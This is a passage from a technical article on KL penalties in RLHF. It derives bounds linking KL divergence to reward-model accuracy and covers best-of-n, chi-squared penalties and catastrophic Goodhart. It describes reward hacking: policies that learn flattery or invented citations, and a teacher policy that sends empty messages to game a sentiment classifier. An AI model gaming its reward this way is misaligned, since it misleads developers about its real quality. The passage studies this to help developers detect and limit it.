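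Adding k3 to the loss, as the popular algorithm GRPO does, trained stably in their experiments, but its gradient is biased. At each token, it equals the gradient of the forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) states that k2 has a biased value but an unbiased gradient, so it combines k2's gradient with k3's unbiased value. Whatever the implementation, a developer should measure $K$ rather than infer it from the presence of a penalty.

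### From K to an error rate

Suppose a reward model wrongly ranks a share $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ of the reference policy's pairs and a share $\epsilon_\pi$ of the current policy's pairs. We can derive a limit on $\epsilon_\pi$ in three steps.

The first step is to find the KL divergence for a pair of responses to the same prompt. If both are drawn independently from the policy, their probabilities multiply, so the pair's log ratio is the sum of the two responses' log ratios, and its average is $2K$. If one response comes from the policy and the other from the reference policy, the average is $K$.

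Next, mark each pair "right" or "wrong" according to whether the reward model ranks it correctly. This reduces everything about the pair to one of two outcomes. The KL divergence between the two policies' outcomes is

$$d(\epsilon_\pi\,\|\,\epsilon_{\text{ref}})=\epsilon_\pi\ln\frac{\epsilon_\pi}{\epsilon_{\text{ref}}}+(1-\epsilon_\pi)\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_\pi}{1-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}}$$

The last step is the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same summary to samples from two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. Among the wrong pairs, for instance, the individual log ratios contribute at least as much to the total as the single term $\epsilon_\pi\ln(\epsilon_\pi/\epsilon_{\text{ref}})$, because lumping the pairs together discards any differences between them. The same is true of the right pairs. Therefore

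$$d(\epsilon_\pi\,\|\,\epsilon_{\text{ref}})\le 2K$$

or at most $K$ when only one response comes from the policy.

With 80% accuracy on reference pairs, $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.2. If accuracy on the policy's pairs is 70%, the left side is $0.3\ln1.5+0.7\ln0.875=0.028$, so $K$ must be at least 0.014. The other rows below come from the same calculation:

| Accuracy on new pairs | Smallest K, both from the policy | Smallest K, one from each |
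|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 70% | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 60% | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.112 | 0.223 |
| 0% | 0.805 | 1.609 |

At a $K$ of about 0.11 nats, the reward model's accuracy could have fallen from 80% to 50% or risen to 100%, since both changes need the same $K$. Over a 500-token response, that is about 0.0002 nats per token. Above about 0.8 nats, the bound allows any accuracy from 0% to 100%. Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats are far above that limit.

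A more accurate reward model doesn't extend that range by much. The bound stops ruling anything out once $K$ reaches $\tfrac12\ln(1/\epsilon_{\text{ref}})$, which is 1.5 nats for an accuracy of 95% and 2.3 nats for 99%. For the bound to rule anything out at 5 nats, the reward model would have to get fewer than one in 22,000 reference pairs wrong.

Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but looser version. It states that two probabilities can differ by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which here means

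$$|\epsilon_\pi-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}|\le\sqrt{K}$$

The square-root estimate allows accuracy to fall by 12 points at $K=0.014$, where the exact calculation allows 10, and by 33 points at $K=0.11$, where the exact calculation allows 30. That is close enough for a quick calculation. Even very small divergences matter, since by this estimate a $K$ of 0.01 already permits a change of 10 points.

### What the calculation assumes

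The starting accuracy has to come from the reference policy's pairs, not from the benchmark. The reward model in the earlier example gets 90% on a benchmark but 72% on reference pairs. With the correct starting accuracy of 72%, accuracy can fall to 50% once $K$ reaches 0.054 nats, whereas starting from 90% would wrongly put that threshold at 0.26 nats.

Both sets of pairs must also use the same prompts and the same labelling rule. If the reference pairs used different prompts, the KL divergence between the two prompt distributions has to be added to $2K$. That divergence is infinite if the run includes any prompts the reference pairs could never contain. If the labellers become stricter halfway through, accuracy can change even if the policy does not drift.

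Labellers often discard ties, which are pairs in which neither response is better. The bound still holds if each tie is counted as half a win. If ties are discarded, the limit becomes $2K$ divided by the share of the policy's pairs that remain. When only half remain, accuracy can fall from 80% to 50% at a $K$ of 0.056, half the figure in the table.

Finally, both $K$ and accuracy are averages over prompts. A $K$ of 0.08 could mean 0.8 nats on a tenth of the prompts and no change on the rest. Accuracy on that tenth could then fall almost to zero, while overall accuracy fell only from 80% to about 72%.

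### How realistic the worst case is

The bound covers every possible arrangement of errors, including some that no real reward model has. If a reward model were equally likely to be wrong about every pair of responses, its accuracy would be the same at every $K$.

The worst case can be realistic. Suppose that 44.7% of the reference policy's responses are written in a confident, expert style, and that the reward model ranks any two of these in the wrong order but ranks every other pair correctly. Two random reference responses are both in this style 20% of the time, so accuracy on reference pairs is 80%. A policy that always used this style would have a $K$ of $\ln(1/0.447)=0.80$ nats and an accuracy of zero, as the bound allows.

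Smaller changes also come close to the bound. If the policy used the confident style 70.7% of the time, accuracy would be 50% and $K$ would be 0.138, compared with the bound's 0.112. Lowering accuracy to 70% would take a $K$ of 0.020, compared with the bound's 0.014. The gap exists because the policy samples its two responses independently, so it can't make a misranked pair more likely without also producing each of the two responses more often in other pairs.

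### What a cap on the density ratio adds

$K$ averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so a policy can make a rare response thousands of times more likely at a modest $K$, as long as it still gives that response only occasionally. Capping the density ratio itself at $c$ prevents such large increases. If no response becomes more than $c$ times as likely, no pair becomes more than $c^2$ times as likely, so $\epsilon_\pi\le c^2\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$.

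Best-of-n sampling has such a cap. Rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be the share of them that score below a given response. Assume that no two responses tie. For a response at position $u$ to win, the other $n-1$ samples must all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ samples could be the winner. The density ratio is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, which is never more than $n$. Averaging its logarithm over the winning responses gives

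$$K=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table gives this value for three choices of $n$, along with the forward KL. It also gives the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2]-1$, which averages the squared density ratio and is therefore more sensitive to large values:

| n | K (nats) | Largest density ratio | χ² | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
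| 4 | 0.64 | 4 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 | 7.26 | 12.2 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 1,024 | 511 | 1,016 |

The formula for $\chi^2$ is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. It comes from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), which uses the data-processing inequality to bound several divergences for best-of-n.

Many papers treated the formula for $K$ as exact until 2024, when *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues) showed that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so $K$ can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 for $n=16$ and keeps growing as $n$ increases. The formula exceeds the true $K$ by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely response. If no response has a probability above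 1 in 10,000, the formula is at most 0.05 nats too high for $n=16$. To guarantee the same for $n=1{,}024$, every response must have a probability below about 1 in 40 million, and short answers to easy questions may be more likely than that.

The chi-squared divergence also gives a limit on the error rate. The error rate on the policy's pairs equals the error rate on reference pairs after weighting each pair by its density ratio, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how strongly the weights and the errors can coincide:

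$$|\epsilon_\pi-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}|\le\sqrt{\chi^2_{\text{pair}}\;\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(1-\epsilon_{\text{ref}})}$$

If $\chi^2$ is the same for every prompt, as it is for best-of-n without ties, then $1+\chi^2_{\text{pair}}=(1+\chi^2)^2$. The table compares the highest error rates that the three bounds allow for pairs of best-of-n responses:

| n | Errors on reference pairs | KL bound | χ² bound | Density ratio cap |
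|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 55% | 80% |
| 4 | 1% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 16 | 1% | 88% | 83% | no limit |

The cap helps most when errors are rare and $n$ is small. A reward model that is wrong on 1% of reference pairs is at least 84% accurate on best-of-4 responses, whereas the KL bound guarantees only 58%.

A KL penalty in reinforcement learning doesn't cap the density ratio between the policy and the reference model. Under the exact solution, this ratio grows exponentially with the score, so a response that the reward model scores very highly can become vastly more likely. A developer can estimate $1+\chi^2$ by averaging the density ratio over the policy's own samples, but a few rare responses can account for most of that average, so a finite sample will often underestimate it. The true value of $1+\chi^2$ is at least $e^K$, where $K$ is the KL divergence in nats, so at 5 nats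 it is at least 148.

### Separating prompt shift from policy drift

Tang and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to bound a different kind of error. They consider how far the average reward under the learned reward model can be from the average true reward, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a trained policy, this difference is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution of its training data, and $\chi^2$ compares the policy's prompts and responses with that data. The first factor, which they call the coverage coefficient, is then at most the product of a prompt part and a policy part:

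$$C\le C_{\text{prompt}}\times C_{\text{pol}}$$

$C_{\text{prompt}}$ depends only on the prompts. If the reward model's training prompts were half code and half general chat, but the run uses 90% code, the ratios are 1.8 for code and 0.2 for chat. $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is then $\sqrt{0.5\times1.8^2+0.5\times0.2^2}=1.28$, so this shift can increase the bound by up to 28%. If the run includes prompts that could never have appeared in the training data, there is no finite bound.

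$C_{\text{pol}}$ measures how far the policy has moved on the worst single prompt, whereas $K$ is an average over prompts. A small $K$ therefore doesn't guarantee a small $C_{\text{pol}}$, though a large $K$ does guarantee a large one. If $K$ is 5 nats, $C_{\text{pol}}$ is at least $\sqrt{148}$, or about 12. With a typical reward error of 0.1, the bound would be at least 1.2, which is above the scale's maximum of 1.

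This usefully separates two causes of failure, but it is hard to apply to a downloaded reward model. Tang and colleagues assume that the reference policy, or a mixture they treat as the reference, also generated the reward model's training responses. If other models generated them, $C_{\text{pol}}$ has to compare the policy with those models, and the $K$ in the training log doesn't measure that distance. $L_{\text{train}}$ can't be obtained from a benchmark either, because it requires the true reward of each response, and preference labels show only which of two responses is better.

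### Training does not drift at random

The bounds are the same for all policies with the same $K$, so they don't account for how training moves the policy towards responses with high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Suppose a reference policy answers a question correctly 70% of the time. Another 20% of its answers are plainly wrong, and 10% are wrong but plausible. The reward model scores these three kinds of answer 1, 0 and 2. If a pair contains one right and one wrong answer, the reward model ranks it correctly whenever the wrong one is plainly wrong, which is two thirds of the time. Now apply the exact solution of the penalised objective with $\beta=1$. The shares become 67% correct, 7% plainly wrong and 26% plausible but wrong. The average score has risen from 0.9 to 1.19, although slightly fewer answers are correct, and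 the reward model's accuracy on pairs with one right answer has fallen from 67% to 21%. All this happens at a $K$ of 0.145 nats. (The accuracy excludes ties, so the stricter allowance for discarded pairs applies.)

If the policy had instead stopped giving plausible wrong answers, the change would have been of similar size ($K$ = 0.105), but accuracy on these pairs would have risen to 100%. Training moves the policy toward these answers because of the reward model's mistake. Tang and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop, in which the policy moves to where the reward model is less reliable and optimisation then amplifies the reward model's errors.

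A reward model can overrate the policy's responses on average without becoming less accurate at comparing them with each other. Mroueh shows that if scores under the reference policy have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the average score can rise by at most $s\sqrt{2K}$ at a KL divergence of $K$. When the scores are exactly normal, the best policy for the penalised objective reaches this limit. For example, if $s=1$ and a quarter of the variance in scores is normally distributed error unrelated to true quality, then at $K=2$ that policy's average score rises by 2 points, of which 1.5 are real improvement and 0.5 is overrating. But the overrating shifts the whole distribution of errors by 0.5, so it cancels when the reward model compares two of the policy's responses, and accuracy on those pairs doesn't change.

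Comparing the policy's responses with the reference policy's can reveal that the reward model overrates the policy, even when comparing the policy's responses with each other does not. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n response outscores a fresh reference response at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, and exactly that often when there are no ties. For $n=16$ this is 94%, regardless of the reward model's quality. If people prefer the best-of-16 response only 60% of the time, the reward model must be wrong on at least 34% of these pairs. A developer who measures accuracy only on pairs of the policy's own responses could therefore see stable accuracy while the reward model greatly overstates how much the policy has improved.

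## Finding reward model errors the policy can reach at small KL

The bounds allow accuracy to collapse at a $K$ below 1 nat, but this happens only if the reward model makes errors that the policy can reach at that $K$. A small $K$ is enough to turn an occasional bad response into a frequent one, and training pushes the policy towards that response if the reward model overrates it. This is the counterargument to a common defence of the KL penalty, which is that serious errors occur on strange text that the reference policy almost never writes, so the penalty keeps them out of reach.

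### The cost of making a rare response common

Take any class of responses, such as those that open by flattering the user. Suppose the reference policy produces the class with probability $p$ and the trained policy with probability $q$. Sort every response into "in the class" or "not in the class". By the data-processing inequality, $K$ is at least the KL divergence between these two-way outcomes:

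$$K_{\min}=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A policy can reach this minimum exactly by multiplying the probability of every response in the class by $q/p$ and that of every other response by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The log ratio then takes only two values, and averaging them gives the formula.

| Share under the reference policy | Share under the trained policy | Smallest K (nats) | Density ratio in the class |
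|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.83 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.76 | 500 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 100,000 |

In the top row, the class contributes $0.5\ln10=1.15$ nats, and the other responses, which have become less common, contribute $0.5\ln(0.5/0.95)=-0.32$.

The one-in-a-million response adds little more KL than the 5% one because its log ratio of 11.5 applies to only a tenth of the policy's responses. Making a class ten times rarer under the reference policy adds $2.3q$ nats. Every row of the table fits within Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats. At 10 nats, a policy could always give responses that the reference policy produces once in 22,000 tries.

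The KL penalty may permit a response that training never finds. If the policy didn't change during a run of two million samples, a one-in-a-million response would appear about twice, and a one-in-a-billion response almost certainly wouldn't appear at all. Training can still reach very rare responses gradually if each small step towards them raises the score.

### Flaws the reference policy already has

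The exact solution of the penalised objective shows which responses become more common. Dividing its formula for one response by its formula for another cancels $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

If the reference policy is equally likely to give two responses, the optimal policy under a KL penalty favors the one with the higher reward score. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to explain failures in image generators. When the reward measured only whether the text in an image was legible, training produced noisy images with blurry backgrounds.

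The same thing can happen with length, formatting or flattery. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but one opens with a compliment and scores 0.2 points higher. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the best policy gives the flattering answer about 55 times ($e^4$) as often as the plain one. The KL penalty doesn't favour the plain answer, because the reference policy gives both equally often.

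This also gives the score advantage at which a flaw becomes common. If a flaw adds $\Delta$ points to the score and flawed responses are otherwise like the rest, the best policy multiplies the odds of the flaw by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Raising the flaw's frequency from 5% to 50% raises its odds from 1/19 to 1, so $\Delta=\beta\ln19$. At $\beta=0.05$, that is 0.15 points, an advantage at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts the flawed response is preferred only 54% of the time. The one-in-a-million response needs an advantage of 0.58 points to reach 10%.

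A benchmark can easily miss a bias of 0.15 points, because the bias changes the result of a comparison only when the two scores would otherwise be within 0.15 points of each other. Many benchmark pairs are much further apart.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A more extreme possibility is that the reward model gives enormous scores to a few very rare responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the score into true quality plus an error and ask what happens when the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

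$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{at}\,P(r>t)=\infty\quad\text{for every }a>0$$

They prove that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a $K$ as close to zero as you like. The construction is simple. Choose a threshold $t$, raise the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, and scale down the rest. Those responses score more than $t$ and now appear a share $c/t$ of the time, so they add at least $c$ to the average. The cost is roughly

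$$K\approx\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so $K$ tends to zero as $t$ increases.

For example, suppose scores start at 1 and the probability of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$. With $c=10$:

| Threshold t | Reference share above t | Policy share above t | K (nats) | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 14.9 |
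| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 | 15.0 |

The gain in average score can grow while $K$ shrinks. If the policy's share above $t$ is $t^{-0.8}$ instead of $10/t$, then at a threshold of ten billion the average score rises by 150 points at a $K$ of 0.0000005 nats. If true quality is light-tailed, its average barely changes when $K$ is near zero, however much the score rises. This outcome is called "catastrophic Goodhart".

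A light tail reverses this conclusion. Suppose the probability of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, and the policy again raises it to $10/t$. The average score rises by 10 points, but $K$ is 9.7 nats at $t=100$ and 9.9 at $t=1{,}000$. Moving to rarer responses no longer reduces $K$, because their log-probability falls as fast as their score rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails a fixed $K$ limits the average score, and that the possible gain disappears as $K$ goes to zero. If the error is also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average true quality without limit.

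The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist at small $K$, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not end at one, depending on how reinforcement learning explores. They think it more likely that both the score and $K$ would grow. They worry more about runs that hold $K$ at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' did. In such a run, once the average score is large, the policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

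### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

The main evidence against this argument is that Kwa and colleagues found no clear heavy tails in their own measurements. They tested an OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and the Starling 7B-alpha reward model. One test used 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. In another, Starling scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat. They compared each set of scores with normal and exponential distributions. They also applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how slowly a tail falls off. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should stabilize.

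The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the text from Llama both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier. The Llama result matters more because a real reference policy generates text, not random tokens.

Sampling reveals little about events too rare to appear in the sample, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method designed for attacks on language models. The best sequence scored about 2.6 points above the average, but its log probability under Llama was $-1{,}340$. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026 points. For these two models, then, bizarre adversarial text raises the average score very little for the KL divergence it adds.

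This evidence is limited because the search covered a tiny part of a space of more than $10^{2000}$ sequences, and the tests measured the tail of the whole score rather than the tail of its error. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, since heavy tails in the error and in true quality could cancel out.

Later papers come close to repeating this measurement on newer reward models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, state that open reward models "often appear approximately light-tailed" on familiar prompts, and a plot of scores from their own half-billion-parameter reward model looks light-tailed too. They then made the tails heavy by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. With these scores, training under the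 KL penalty became unstable, and the score from a stronger reward model no longer rose steadily with the training score. The transformation preserves every ranking, so a benchmark can't show whether a reward model has heavy tails.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies the Hill estimator prompt by prompt, but uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. It scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. Its estimates don't show whether a reward model gives rare responses enormous scores.

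*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest later test and covers newer and larger reward models, but it measures something different. For 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, it compared the share of correct answers in the top-scoring eighth of 32 responses per prompt with the average share. The top-scoring responses were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them on the programming test MBPP+. In one of the worst cases, choosing the response that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random. In another, with the much larger Nemotron-340B, the loss was 7.6 points.

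The spread of the top scores did not predict these failures. It had an AUC of 0.355 for predicting where limiting $n$ would help. (AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Comparing correctness in the top eighth with average correctness had an AUC of 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy had 0.972. Both use correctness labels, which the shape of the score distribution can't replace.

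### Why light tails are not enough

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation in their experiments, although light-tailed, independent errors should not produce it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent, because responses with large errors also tend to be bad. Gui and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors vary most on the worst responses, even normally distributed errors make best-of-n worse than choosing at random once n is large enough.

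The same problem affects the KL-penalised objective. Suppose half the reference policy's responses are good and half are bad. Good ones score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and bad ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Both distributions are normal. A good response usually outscores a bad one, but the highest scores mostly belong to bad responses that the reward model has badly overrated. Applying the exact solution gives:

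| Policy | K (nats) | Good responses | Accuracy on a good and a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 50% | 67% |
| β = 3 | 0.14 | 54% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 1.46 | 38% | 19% |
| β = 0.5 | 8.5 | 2% | 1% |

A little optimisation improves the responses, even though the reward model's accuracy has already fallen to chance. Further optimisation makes them much worse. No response has an extreme score, so a check for heavy tails would not detect the problem.

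Light tails therefore rule out only the case where the score grows without limit while $K$ stays almost zero. Ordinary overoptimisation can still happen at one or two nats.

### Charging more for large density ratios

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing the KL penalty with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare responses more heavily. KL is the average log density ratio over the policy's responses, while $\chi^2$ is the average of the ratio itself, minus 1. A response that has become 100,000 times as likely counts as 11.5 in the KL average and about 100,000 in the $\chi^2$ average.

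This changes which responses the policy can reach with a small penalty. Raising a class from 5% to 50% gives a $\chi^2$ of at least 4.3, while raising a one-in-a-million class to 10% gives about 10,000, even though the two changes had almost the same KL. In the heavy-tailed example, $\chi^2$ grows from 10,000 to 10 million as the threshold rises from 100 to 100,000, even though $K$ falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence of order 2, which equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, also limits the average score for a broad family of heavy tails.

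Laidlaw and colleagues' argument starts from the correlation between the reward model's score and true quality on the reference policy's responses. Call the correlation $\kappa$, measure each improvement in standard deviations under the reference policy, and assume $\kappa$ is positive. Then

$$\text{true improvement}\;\ge\;\frac1\kappa\Big(\text{score improvement}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

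If $\kappa=0.8$ and the score rises by one standard deviation, then at $\chi^2=1$ true quality must rise by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$ standard deviations. With the same $\kappa$ and score gain, raising $\chi^2$ to 4.3 increases the subtracted term from 0.6 to 1.24, and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. A developer would have to estimate $\kappa$ on reference responses rather than benchmark responses.

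Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in an RLHF experiment with a larger reward model as the standard of truth. The figures are medians over five random seeds, each at the best penalty strength tried:

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

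Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. The $\chi^2$ policy's lead of 0.13 is about half the KL policies' standard deviation, so five seeds are too few to establish that it produces better responses. Its smaller spread suggests it may be more consistent.

The $\chi^2$ penalty also does less for flaws that are already common. A flaw that appears in 5% of reference responses can become at most 20 times as likely, so no penalty based on density ratios will be applied to a very large ratio. However, the best policy under $\chi^2$ responds less sharply to scores than the best policy under KL. Zhang and colleagues show that it multiplies each reference probability by the score minus a threshold, and gives zero probability to responses below the threshold. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and score 1.0 and 0.8, a threshold of 0 makes the first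 1.25 times as likely as the second, compared with 55 times under KL at $\beta=0.05$. Stronger optimisation raises the threshold, and at 0.79 the first would be 21 times as likely.

### When the reference policy is an imitation of people

Staying near the reference policy is reassuring partly because developers trained that policy to write as people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy close to such an imitation is not necessarily close to the people it imitates.

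KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the reference policy gives it a probability of 1% because no finite training set could rule it out. The KL divergence from people to the reference policy is then only 0.01 nats. A trained policy identical to the reference policy has a $K$ of zero, yet its KL divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes takes that action. Training an imitator minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which increases only slightly when the imitator gives some probability to actions that people avoid.

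Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weights every computable explanation of human behaviour, with more weight on simpler ones. One such explanation is "people behave as they have so far until event $E$, then do whatever maximises this reward". If $E$ has never happened, this explanation fits past behaviour as well as the ordinary one does, so it loses weight only for its extra length, halving with each extra bit. If the description takes 20 extra bits, the altered explanation gets at least $2^{-20}$ of the ordinary one's weight. A policy that follows the altered explanation then has a total KL divergence from the imitator of about $20\ln2$, or 14 nats, however long it acts.

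More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this imitator is unrealistic, so they tested parts of the argument on a real model.

In their experiment, the language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a policy trained from the same model wrote the teacher's. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the policy's design capped the total KL for the conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

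With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher policy learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving half the maximum reward. The first few empty messages used much of the budget, but later ones added almost no KL because the reference model also assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the policy also moved toward empty messages, but less reliably. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-turbo, conversations from the untrained model won 84.7% of the time against those from the 10-nat policies and 88.7% against those from the 20-nat policies.

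Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat policies are further from human conversation than from the reference model. They also found that in longer conversations with the same total budget, silence stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20, even though the average $K$ per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to track the total $K$.

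The experiment used a crude reward and a raw pretrained model, so it doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF runs fail this way. It does show that a policy can incur a KL penalty once to enter a bad pattern, then continue at little further penalty because the reference model also gives the pattern a high probability of continuing. As a remedy, the paper proposes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible explanation of the behavior being imitated. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. There is no practical way to build such an imitator yet.

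### A check before training

Before any reinforcement learning, a developer can look for reward model errors that the policy could reach at small KL. The developer samples, say, 64 responses from the reference policy to each of 1,000 of the run's own prompts, at the temperature that training will use. The reward model scores all of them, and people or a reliable checker compare the top-scoring response to each prompt with a random response to the same prompt, without seeing the scores. If the top responses are no better than the random ones, the reward model is already failing under mild optimisation. If they are better, the result is less conclusive. By Gui and colleagues' analysis, a pool of 64 can't show what would happen at a larger $n$, and best-of-64 has a $K$ of at most 3.2 nats.

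The next step is to read the highest-scoring responses and list their recurring flaws. Other reward models can help decide which responses to read first. He et al. look for samples that rank much higher under the training reward than under two other reward models, and the same comparison can be used on text responses.

The developer then estimates how often each flaw occurs among all the reference responses, not just the high-scoring ones. A search rule or small classifier can count the flawed responses, but when a flaw is rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of sound responses can't measure a flaw that occurs in 0.1% of all responses unless people check what it flags.

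Finally, the formula for $K_{\min}$ converts each frequency to a cost. Suppose the count gave these shares:

| Flaw | Share of reference responses | K to reach 50% (nats) | Score advantage needed at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless bullet points | 20% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Opening compliment | 5% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Invented citation | 0.2% | 2.42 | 0.31 |

A run that reaches 5 nats could amplify any of these flaws. The developer can test whether training would favour each one by adding it to some sound responses, or removing it from flawed ones, and scoring both versions with the reward model. If a compliment adds 0.4 points, the best policy at $\beta=0.05$ would use one in 99% of its responses. If needless bullet points lower the score, training will make them rarer, even if amplifying them would take little KL.

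If 60,000 independent samples contain no examples of a flaw, its frequency is below about 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence. Raising it to 10% of responses would then require a KL divergence of at least 0.67 nats, and raising it to 50% would require at least 4.3 nats. Several samples from the same prompt are not independent, so 64 responses to each of 1,000 prompts give a weaker guarantee, particularly for a flaw that only a few prompts provoke.

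## Choosing the strength of the penalty

A policy can reach many reward model errors at a KL divergence of less than 1 nat from the reference model, so no practical KL budget excludes all of them. The size of the budget still matters, because overoptimisation usually gets worse as the policy moves further from the reference model. But the developer only sets β, and the resulting KL divergence also depends on the scale of the scores, the learning rate and the length of training.

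### What determines K

The best policy under the penalised objective depends on the scores and β only through the ratio $r/\beta$. Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The exponential factor then moves the whole distribution up by $s^2/\beta$ without changing its width, and the KL divergence of that move is

$$K=\frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

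Only the spread among responses to the same prompt counts towards $s$, since adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing. Doubling the scores or halving β quadruples K:

| β | K when s = 0.5 | K when s = 1 | K when s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 1,250 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The large values show that a β of 0.01 or 0.05 may do little to hold the policy near the reference. They are not predictions, because real score distributions have no usable upper tail that far out. Training often ends long before the policy reaches the optimum, and K then depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

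Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, K grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This is expected if successive updates push the parameters in a consistent direction, because the distance moved is then proportional to the number of steps, and for small moves K is proportional to the square of that distance. At that rate, a run that reaches 2 nats after 200 steps would reach 8 after 400 and 50 after 1,000. A higher learning rate reaches the same K in fewer steps. In Gao and colleagues' runs with stronger penalties, K levelled off.

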